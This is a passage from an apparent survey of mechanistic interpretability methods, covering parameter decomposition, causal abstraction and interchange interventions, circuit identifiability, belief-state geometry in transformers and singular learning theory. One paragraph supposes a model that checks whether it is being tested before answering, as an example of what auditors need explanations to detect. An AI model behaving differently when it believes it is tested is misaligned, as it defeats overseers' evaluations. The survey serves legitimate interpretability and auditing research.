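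One pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. Both its members are needed on more than 96% of tokens, and the middle factor is large for short distances and small or negative for long ones. This holds in several heads, although one contributes the most, so a researcher who looked for a single "previous-token head" would have missed part of the mechanism. When the developers ablated the query subcomponents one at a time, only removing the one in this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

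Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with one key subcomponent that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there". Together they detect phrases such as "it seems" and "there are". The query subcomponent also responds to the verb in "she is", but it usually isn't causally important there, because neither key subcomponent responds to "she". The three subcomponents sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

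These accounts describe in detail how a layer computes its attention patterns, which attribution graphs that hold those patterns fixed could not do. The developers studied three attention behaviours, mostly in one layer, and did not trace how later layers use the results.

### A short explanation that fits too well

The developers also built attribution graphs whose nodes are subcomponents. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction, once with an adversary and once without.

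| | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents in the graph | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with only these | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability under adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

In the small graph, one path carries the information that "princess" is female forward through attention, and another detects that a pronoun may follow "lost". The same six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost", but they give it a higher probability than the full model does, because the graph leaves out the parts that favour other words. The prediction fails when certain combinations of those parts are switched on.

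Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that methods which search for circuits without an adversary are likely to find too few parts, which would affect much of the published work on circuits. The example supports this conclusion, but the larger graph may contain too many parts. An adversary that works on a single sentence could exploit noise specific to that sentence, so some of the 150 subcomponents may be there only to counteract that noise. Nobody has completely explained the larger graph.

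Ablations of the original model provide firmer evidence about individual parts. In a formula with an open angle bracket, the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents reduced this to 0.046 and shifted the model towards other closing symbols, as if it retained the information that something needed closing but not which symbol was needed. Removing the main attention subcomponent on the path from "princess" changed the model's top prediction from "her" to "his".

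The researchers who developed attribution graphs acknowledge that even an accurate one is not a complete explanation. It records how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt, but not the function connecting them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone.

### Editing emoticons by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should affect that job and little else. The developers chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its reading direction but replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face.

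They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small correction to a weight matrix from examples. They measured how likely "o" became relative to the disturbance elsewhere. LoRA with 10 examples did better than the manual edit on the text around emoticons, but worse on text in general. With 947 examples, it did better on both.

The edit worked without any training, which is encouraging for cases where examples are scarce. But the developers say they picked the task because the model had several subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The experiment shows that at least one subcomponent has a specific job, but it gives little evidence about how many do.

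### Objections and replies

Adam Shai objects that parameter decomposition repeats activation decomposition with parameters in place of activations. The objection has some merit. Both approaches learn a long list of parts and assume that only a few matter on each input, and the example with A, B, C and D shows that the parts a parameter decomposition finds depend partly on the data. But these parts must add up to the real weights, so every combination of them is a network with the original architecture. A transcoder can compute functions that the original network could not. Some transcoders failed when the test conditions changed, which suggests that this difference matters in practice.

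A related worry is that the most important circuits may be useful on most tokens. A circuit that steers a story towards a happy ending might be active throughout the story, and a method that favors rarely used mechanisms could then split it up or miss it. The pair of subcomponents for recent tokens shows that VPD can keep a mechanism that is almost always active, but that mechanism is very simple, and it is unclear whether VPD would also keep a more complicated one.

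Other critics ask what happens when two mechanisms share parameters. They can share an individual weight, since many subcomponents can contribute to it, but sharing a whole subcomponent is harder because the clustering puts each one in exactly one group. The clustering also considers only subcomponents that the network needs on the same token, so it may fail to group the query and key of an induction head, which act on different tokens. The developers rarely used the groups because they found single subcomponents interpretable enough, so most of their evidence is about subcomponents rather than mechanisms as they define them.

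Critics also worry that a decomposition could leave most of the computation in large components that nobody can explain. In this model the leftover is small, since removing it raises the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. Removing the parts that count as unimportant on each token has a larger effect, raising the loss to 2.94. Some important subcomponents are also hard to interpret, such as one on the path from "princess" that responds to both female names and scientific contexts.

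The approach has not yet been shown to work on large models. VPD uses a separate transformer to predict causal importances. The published dimensions of this transformer imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. The developers also say that several settings need extensive tuning for each new model. They expect that a version for narrow purposes could use less compute by decomposing a model only for the texts of interest.

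Large networks may not have definite mechanisms at all. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network has separable parts and does not use all of them on every input. In a footnote they warn that calling their components the true mechanisms requires accepting "philosophically that such mechanisms can be said to exist in non-toy networks". Their own test gives some reason to doubt that they do. When they repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the writing directions of subcomponents in one run had an average similarity of only 0.48 with their closest counterparts in another. Transcoders trained to preserve the output scored even lower, at 0.35 to 0.44, but those trained in the usual way scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a range of equally faithful decompositions, as there may be for SAEs.

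A short description is not necessarily a true one. The six-part graph for "her" is short and clear but badly incomplete, and VPD relies on the adversary to reject such descriptions. Among the remaining descriptions, the developers prefer those with few parts, low rank and infrequent use. They concede that these are only proxies for the simplicity of a computation, which nobody yet knows how to measure in general.

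## The view that the field lacks a standard for what counts as an explanation

A description of a network can be short and readable and still be wrong. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One researcher thinks it first computes a + b and then adds c, while another thinks it starts with b + c. Both accounts predict every output correctly, so only evidence from inside the network can decide between them. Some researchers think the field's most serious gap is the lack of an agreed standard for when an account of a network's internals is true, whether the account is about latents, shapes or parameters.

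### Swapping one number

The most developed proposal for such a standard is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Under this standard, an algorithm correctly describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input and a source input, then repeat the base run with activations copied from the source run into the part of the network that supposedly holds a certain variable. This is activation patching, except that researchers first use the algorithm to predict the result.

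Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm (a + b) + c, replacing the base's a + b, which is 3, with the source's, which is 9, changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. If researchers make the same swap in the part of the network that they think holds a + b, the network should also output 12.

One swap is not enough, however. If that part really held b + c, the swap would replace 5 with 11, and 1 + 11 is also 12. Changing the source to (4, 5, 7) separates the two accounts:

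| What the copied part really holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| b alone | 9 | 9 |
| The final sum | 15 | 16 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general condition as

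τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω turns i into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The condition is that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it.

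In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of objects and has to classify the pairs as alike if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Two of its hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are equal only if x₁ = x₂. The map translates these two numbers into "same" if they are equal and "different" otherwise, ignoring the size of the difference.

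Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neuron. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a network that stores two variables in two neurons, but rotated by 20 degrees. The values (1, 0) become roughly (0.94, −0.34), so neither neuron holds either variable. Researchers can rotate the activations back, swap one variable, restore the original rotation and let the network continue. Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation by adjusting it until the swaps produce the outputs the expected algorithm would give. In a network trained on a hierarchical equality task, researchers could match the expected algorithm to the activations after a rotation, but not to groups of neurons.

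### When the map does the work

A rotation is a modest kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may apply any reversible map to each layer. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
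3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem's assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabularies. The theorem covers interventions that use values from actual runs, the kind researchers normally make.

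With such a map, the adding network can pass the test without computing a + b. Suppose it starts with b + c instead. The input (1, 2, 3) can still be recovered from its activations, so a complicated enough map can recover it, add 1 and 2, and put the resulting 3 in a slot labelled "a + b", keeping the other information in the remaining slots. When researchers change the 3 to 9, the inverse map has to convert the altered list back into an activation, and by the third assumption some activation makes the network output 12. The network then passes because the map did the addition.

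The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They began with a small network for a hierarchical equality task, with three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, accuracy for the expected algorithm fell substantially at the third layer, which seems to show where the network makes its comparisons. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so this pattern disappeared. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

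They then tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". Their algorithm has a single inner variable, which records the order of the names. Of the four models, only the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task. Random networks had already produced SAE latents with good interpretability scores, but interchange interventions were supposed to be a stricter test because they are causal.

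The maps sometimes failed. One algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first object and computes the answer from that copy and the other three objects. It scored about 50% under every map, although Sutter and colleagues suspect that a larger map would have done better. More importantly, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. The map had evidently learned something about particular names rather than a general variable.

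### Whether restricting the maps begs the question

Researchers who allow only simple maps may miss variables that a network stores in a complicated way, but if they allow any map, nearly every algorithm passes. Most choose linear maps, and so assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is itself in dispute.

The restriction brings the assumption back, but it weakens negative results more than positive ones. If researchers find a variable with a linear map, that is some evidence that the network stores the variable linearly. If they find nothing, the network may not use the algorithm, or it may store the variable in another form. For example, some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, were trained to repeat a series of symbols and used a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the position. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no comparable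 case in a pretrained large language model. Even the circular representation of weekdays lies in a plane that a linear map can isolate.

Some evidence also favours linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start of training. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not build an argument on it. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task themselves. Researchers who used probes had a similar debate about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

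The danger is greatest when researchers train the map on the results of the interventions. In the experiment that replaced "Texas" with "California", researchers did not adjust the latents to make the model say "Sacramento", so the map could contribute far less to the result, though the experiment still relied on the assumption that features are directions.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and point out that philosophers have faced a similar problem before. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that claims that a system carries out a computation become trivial if any mapping between physical and computational states counts. David Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The new theorem shows that a causal requirement doesn't help much if the mapping is unrestricted.

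Geiger, Harding and Icard's solution is to distinguish between implementing an algorithm and being well explained by it. In their example, a circuit for hierarchical equality has one unit that checks whether the first pair match and a second that works out the final answer from all four inputs. The output copies the second unit. No unit compares the second pair, but the two units have equal values exactly when that pair match, so a reversible map can supply the missing comparison. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that this circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately, because the map shows how to control the circuit in the algorithm's terms, but they do not think this makes the algorithm a good explanation of the circuit.

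Geiger, Harding and Icard also hold that a good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child makes two general comparisons. The child should then manage arrows too, once they can tell up from down. If they fail, the explanation was wrong or too broad. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices that switches to Turkish lira.

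This standard has some merit, since the low accuracy on unfamiliar names is a good reason to reject the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained. But researchers still have to decide how unfamiliar the new inputs should be, because the same maps generalised well to new sentences with familiar names.

### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

Even without elaborate maps, several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrowed identifiability from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if the accepted criteria allow only one. Their experiments kept the network and the behaviour fixed and tested how many complete explanations fit, unlike those that compared SAEs with different random seeds.

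They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that matched its activations, and found an average of 535.8 complete sets of labels per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

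A neuron can have more than one label. Suppose it outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. It computes OR if we count outputs above 0.5 as true, and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. The labels of later neurons have to fit this choice of threshold, but more than one choice may work.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

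The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When each hidden layer went from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had only one explanation under the first method, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but using more than four gates did not clearly reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

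These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four different inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so there are few inputs on which two accounts could differ. Some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only in a connection that hardly matters. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may be smaller in large models, but want someone to show this and explain why.

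### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network, so it doesn't matter if several do. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously, noting that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. When critics objected that the swaps in distributed alignment search can work through normally dormant pathways, defenders similarly answered that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls the model.

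This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to steer a model, but it is weaker if the aim is to audit one. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model checks whether it is being tested before it answers. If one explanation includes this check, another leaves it out, and both pass, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model makes the check. The two explanations may predict different behaviour once the model is deployed, in which case the auditor could tell them apart if someone can construct a suitable test.

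The other reply is to add criteria, such as preferring the smallest circuit. But in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation. They also doubt that researchers should dismiss an explanation because an entirely different one has one fewer node. The minimum description length principle, which parameter decomposition relies on, is a more careful version of this preference for simplicity.

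A better criterion would require researchers to justify what they leave out. A circuit that computes XOR by itself may not produce the answer when the whole network is running. Researchers would therefore have to show that the excluded parts make no causal difference, which would probably eliminate some of the 85 circuits. Méloux and colleagues also recommend combining several kinds of evidence, much as Olah and colleagues did for curve detectors, but Méloux and colleagues did not test how many of their own explanations would be supported by all of them.

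### What a mechanistic explanation is

Philosophical accounts begin with what the tests are supposed to establish. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the field as producing explanations that meet four conditions. The explanations must be model-level, meaning they are about the network itself and not the product built around it. They must be ontic, meaning they cite things that really exist in the system, whether or not people find these most helpful. They must be causal-mechanistic, meaning they trace the steps that lead from input to output. Finally, they must be falsifiable.

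Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that has learned to generalise contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of its computations over learned representations. They call the ideal statement of this explanation the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. For the input (1, 2, 3), one account of the adding network gives an intermediate value of 3 and the other gives 5, so the two describe different internal computations even though they agree on the output.

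This is the right goal, but it does not provide a test. To say that a vector of activations "matches" the number 3, a researcher needs a map from vectors to numbers, and Sutter and colleagues showed how easily an unrestricted map can produce a match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has only one ur-explanation. Méloux and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because a single true explanation may exist even if the available tests cannot pick it out.

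Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. They regard it as a precondition for the field's success. Part of their case is that a network can generalise only by exploiting regularities, which make a shorter description possible, and that understanding is closely related to compression. But they admit that a zip file is shorter than the original without being easier to understand. The principle is therefore needed to conclude that people can understand an algorithm because it is compressible, and the evidence for that step so far comes from selected cases. They also acknowledge that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

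Williams and colleagues want philosophers to help clarify such concepts while the research is under way, and the argument about maps supports their case. Sutter and colleagues did not connect their theorem with the older triviality arguments, but Geiger, Harding and Icard did, and could therefore draw on decades of replies to those arguments.

Philosophers have also worked on what it takes for part of a system to represent something. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria: the part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. The third is hard to apply. Suppose a network for hierarchical equality makes a mistake on one unusual pair. It may have misrepresented two different objects as the same, or it may have correctly followed a slightly different algorithm that has an exception for that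 pair. The second account fits the network perfectly but rules out misrepresentation. Anyone who prefers the first must value a simpler algorithm over a more accurate one, so accuracy cannot be the only standard for an explanation.

### From measurement to invariance

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, offer more practical guidance. They compare the field with neuroscience and propose a principle about measurement, which applies to every study, followed by five about the steps from a finding to a mechanism. The research on how language models handle days and months provides an example of what each would rule out:

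| Principle | A claim it would rule out |
|---|---|
| 0. Results depend on how researchers measure | The weekdays form a continuous ring, because steering at a late layer gives smooth changes |
| 1. The unit of explanation is a hypothesis | Seven latents are the mechanism, because an SAE has one for each day |
| 2. A network may contain information that it does not use | Llama counts around its circle of months, because the circle is visible |
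| 3. Showing that a part matters does not show what it does | Mistral adds days by rotation, because moving a point around the circle changes the answer |
| 4. Knowing the parts does not show how they work together | The 28 addition neurons explain the answer "February", although nobody has traced how 14 becomes February |
| 5. A mechanism should be tested for what stays the same | Language models in general add months this way, because Llama does |

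Besides the choice of layer, the measurement principle covers the method of corrupting the input and the choice of metric. Hu and colleagues note that the results of activation patching can change with either of these.

For the first principle, they cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex. Researchers could still decode which task an animal was doing after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for the task. Anyone who had settled on single neurons as the unit of analysis would have missed this. The second principle has a parallel in human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise it.

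Zebra finches illustrate the third. A finch immediately stops singing properly when researchers briefly silence a certain region of its brain, but it recovers its song if they destroy the region permanently. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions downstream, so the immediate effect does not show that the silenced region produces the song. In language models, by contrast, later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head and hide its importance. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation they think a part performs, and to predict which quantities an intervention should and should not change.

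The fourth principle requires experiments on several parts at once. In mice, a region on each side of the brain stays active while the animal prepares a movement. When researchers silenced the region on one side, its activity quickly returned to normal, but when they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing one side alone.

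Researchers who look for invariance may have to return to the first principle. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a language model's algorithm for a task stayed much the same across training and model sizes, while the attention heads that carried it out changed. In that case, a list of heads is too specific to be the explanation. Hu and colleagues therefore describe the principles as a cycle rather than a checklist, and do not expect a single study to address them all.

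Few researchers would object to any of this, and critics of probes made the second point years ago. The principles help identify claims that go beyond the evidence, but they do not set a standard for how much evidence is enough or which maps between networks and algorithms are acceptable. Researchers could treat the map as a measurement choice under the first entry in the table and report how their results change with a more powerful map and with a randomly initialised network, as Sutter and colleagues did. Readers could then at least see how much of an explanation came from the map.

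## The view that the missing piece is a theory of data and learning

The methods discussed so far start with a trained network and search it for structure. Some researchers would rather predict that structure from the training data and how the network learned from it. Naomi Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that without knowing a model's origins, "you don't understand why anything works." A successful theory of this kind could explain, for example, why a network represents Monday close to Tuesday, which sparse decomposition does not explain. Computational mechanics tries to derive such structure from the data, while singular learning theory starts from how a network's loss depends on its parameters.

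### Keeping track of a hidden state

Computational mechanics is a theory of what an observer has to remember to predict a sequence as well as possible. It began as a way to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to transformers. The paper treats the training data as the output of a hidden Markov process, which has several hidden states and emits a token each time it moves between them. The observer sees only the tokens, so the best they can do is maintain a probability for each hidden state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

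One simple process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and then starts again. Call its states Z (about to emit 0), O (about to emit 1) and R (about to emit a random digit). For each token x, a matrix Tₓ lists the probability that the process, starting in one state, emits x and moves to another. If the row vector η holds the current beliefs, Bayes' rule gives the new ones:

η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

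Suppose we start with a probability of 1/3 for each state and see a 1. State Z cannot have emitted it. State O always emits a 1 and moves to R, which contributes 1/3 to R. State R emits a 1 half the time and moves to Z, which contributes 1/6 to Z. So ηT₁ is (1/6, 0, 1/3). Its entries add up to 1/2, and dividing by 1/2 gives the updated probabilities, (1/3, 0, 2/3).

| Tokens so far | Z | O | R | Chance that the next token is 1 |
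|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Three of these belief states give the same prediction for the next token. But an observer who has seen 0 and then 1 knows that a random digit comes next, followed by another 0 and 1, while an observer who has seen 1 and then 0 does not know where in the cycle the process is. According to the theory, a good predictor should therefore keep these belief states apart, even if its only task is to predict the next token, because they give different predictions for later tokens.

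If the process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about which state the process is in. Anyone who knows the process can plot the belief state for every possible sequence, and the theory predicts that the resulting pattern of points will appear in the network's activations.

### A fractal in 64 dimensions

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. If the three states are equally likely at the start, a single A raises the probability of the first to 0.85 and lowers the others to 0.075 each. If a B follows, the probabilities become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. When plotted for all sequences, the belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

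Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of this process, then used linear regression to look for the belief states in its 64-dimensional residual stream. They found a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal.

A regression with 64 inputs might find a pattern that is not there, so they ran several controls. A regression fitted on 20% of the data placed the other 80% correctly. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which input belonged to which point, the regression put all the points near the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training.

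A second process emits two random digits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues found these belief states in the combined activations of all layers, but not in any single layer. The distances between the belief states explained 95% of the variation in the distances between the model's representations of them, compared with 31% for the distances between next-token predictions.

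This is strong evidence for the theory in small networks, because the theory predicted a complicated shape before anyone looked for it. An SAE makes no such prediction. But the processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses the belief states to make its predictions.

### Ten dimensions or 242

The number of hidden states grows quickly when data has several independent parts. If two parts have three states each, an observer could keep a probability for each of the nine combinations, which takes eight free numbers because the nine must add up to 1. The observer could instead keep separate probabilities for each part, which takes only four. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which of these a transformer does in *Transformers learn factored representations*.

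Five processes ran in parallel, each requiring two free numbers to describe, and each combination of their outputs became a single token. The transformer saw 432 such tokens and received no direct information that they had parts. Tracking the processes jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately would take 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. Models with 480 dimensions, which had room for either representation, gave similar results. The representations of the individual processes also lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

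Next, they replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes separate tracking less accurate, because an observer who suspects that a token is noise should discount its evidence about all five parts together. The transformers still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, they later used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards representing the parts separately, even when this makes their predictions worse.

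If this holds for language models, the natural unit is a subspace for each independent part of the data. This is close to the view that the basic units are manifolds, but it would also explain how many dimensions a unit has and where it ends. It conflicts with the usual account of superposition, in which features would all be perpendicular if the layer had enough dimensions. Within each part's subspace, contexts that lead to similar futures would lie close together even if the layer had more dimensions.

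This experiment is less demanding than the one with 36 belief states in one respect: each part's belief state corresponded exactly to a prediction about that part's next output. The results therefore do not show that the model kept any information beyond what it needed to predict the next token.

### Hidden states in ordinary text

Any sequence of tokens can be described as the output of a hidden Markov process if the process may have infinitely many states. Computational mechanics therefore applies to English in principle, but nobody knows the hidden states of English or can compute the pattern that the theory predicts. The belief states would also need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model would have to compress them. The theory does not yet predict what the model would discard, although it might save space by tracking independent parts of the process separately.

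Members of Simplex, the research organisation where Shai works, have made their synthetic data somewhat more realistic. A language model's training data comes from many sources, so the model has to infer both which source a text comes from and that source's hidden state. Simplex (2025) reports that the loss should then fall as a power of the amount of context, and that induction heads are a natural way to identify the source. In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai recovered the predicted shape, a set of cones, from a transformer's activations. Each cone grows or shrinks as the context provides evidence for or against its source.

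*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches large pretrained models for groups of latents whose activity fills a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The main difficulty is that several latents can produce the same shape by tiling one variable, without the model weighing several hypotheses. The paper describes two promising groups but calls its findings preliminary.

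A more direct test is to add a hidden state that the experimenters know. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that even if a transformer represents belief states in a toy language, this does not show that it does so in a natural one. The researchers have a language model write ordinary text while they steer it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions, switching between them according to a process they control. They can then calculate what an ideal reader should believe about the current direction and compare this with a model's activations. The design is good because the text looks natural but the right answer is known. However, a success would concern only one planted variable, and the many variables that shape ordinary writing might behave differently.

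### How fast the good region shrinks

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, asks how precisely the data determine a model's parameters. Consider all the parameter settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε gets smaller, the volume of this region shrinks roughly like

ε^λ

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, or the local learning coefficient when researchers measure it around one particular solution.

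With a single parameter w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

| Loss | Length when ε = 0.01 | Length when ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| Does not depend on w | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 |

The loss w⁴ is flatter than w² near its minimum, so more values of w are nearly as good as the best one. Parameters can also compensate for each other. If the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so λ is 1/2 even though there are two parameters. In an ordinary statistical model, where the data determine all d parameters, λ is d/2, but in a neural network it can be much smaller. Barez and colleagues therefore interpret a small λ as a sign that the network's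 solution has low effective complexity.

The theory also predicts which solution a Bayesian learner will prefer. After n examples, the learner favours the solution with the smallest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 20. After 1,000 examples the simple one wins, by about 55 to 148. After 100,000 the complex one wins, by about 1,230 to 2,058. The learner should switch at around 14,400 examples, and the network's internal structure should change when it does. *Patterning* (2026) calls this preference internal model selection. It is a result about Bayesian learning, however, and engineers train networks by gradient descent, so researchers have to check whether networks behave in the same way.

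### Stages of learning

Developmental interpretability uses these ideas to study how structure forms during training. Timaeus, a research organisation, was announced in October 2023 to develop this approach. At the time, it was unclear whether anyone could estimate the theory's main quantities in large enough networks, and whether its predictions held for realistic models.

The predictions have held up well in small networks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) studies transformers that solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. These models can memorise their training tasks or learn a general method. According to Timaeus, memorising becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, until it is too complex and the model learns the general method instead. The trade-off between loss and complexity also explains why some models adopt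 a simpler solution temporarily. In transformers trained to sort lists, changes in the coefficient marked stages at which the model's behaviour and circuits changed. Timaeus acknowledged that correct predictions about toy models were not enough.

In language models, researchers have estimated the local learning coefficient for one attention head at a time and used it to follow how heads specialise during training, as *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes. *Structural Inference* (2025) uses susceptibilities to describe how a model's components respond to small changes in the mix of data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M, a very small language model. The tokens fell into clusters such as words that start a sentence, mathematical notation and code. The clusters indicate that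 the model responds differently to hundreds of patterns, and much of this structure persists in larger models. But these are also patterns in the text, so the clusters alone do not show how the model computes anything.

*Patterning* reverses the usual aim of interpretability by starting with a desired structure and seeking training data that would produce it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies this approach to biases in reward models, which score other models' answers, using measurements from a 9-billion-parameter model. Reliably changing a model's structure by changing its training data would be better evidence for the theory than a correlation, because researchers would be controlling the supposed cause.

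### Estimating the coefficient in a large network

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of parameters. Researchers instead sample parameter settings near the trained ones, with probability proportional to exp(−τ × loss), and calculate

λ ≈ τ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

For the loss w², the average is 1/(2τ), which gives the correct value of 1/2. For w⁴, it is 1/(4τ), which gives 1/4.

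The usual sampler follows the gradient with added random noise, while a penalty pulls it back towards the trained parameters. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested such samplers on networks without nonlinearities, whose coefficients can be calculated exactly. In networks with up to 100 million parameters, the better samplers' estimates ranked the coefficients roughly correctly over a wide range of step sizes.

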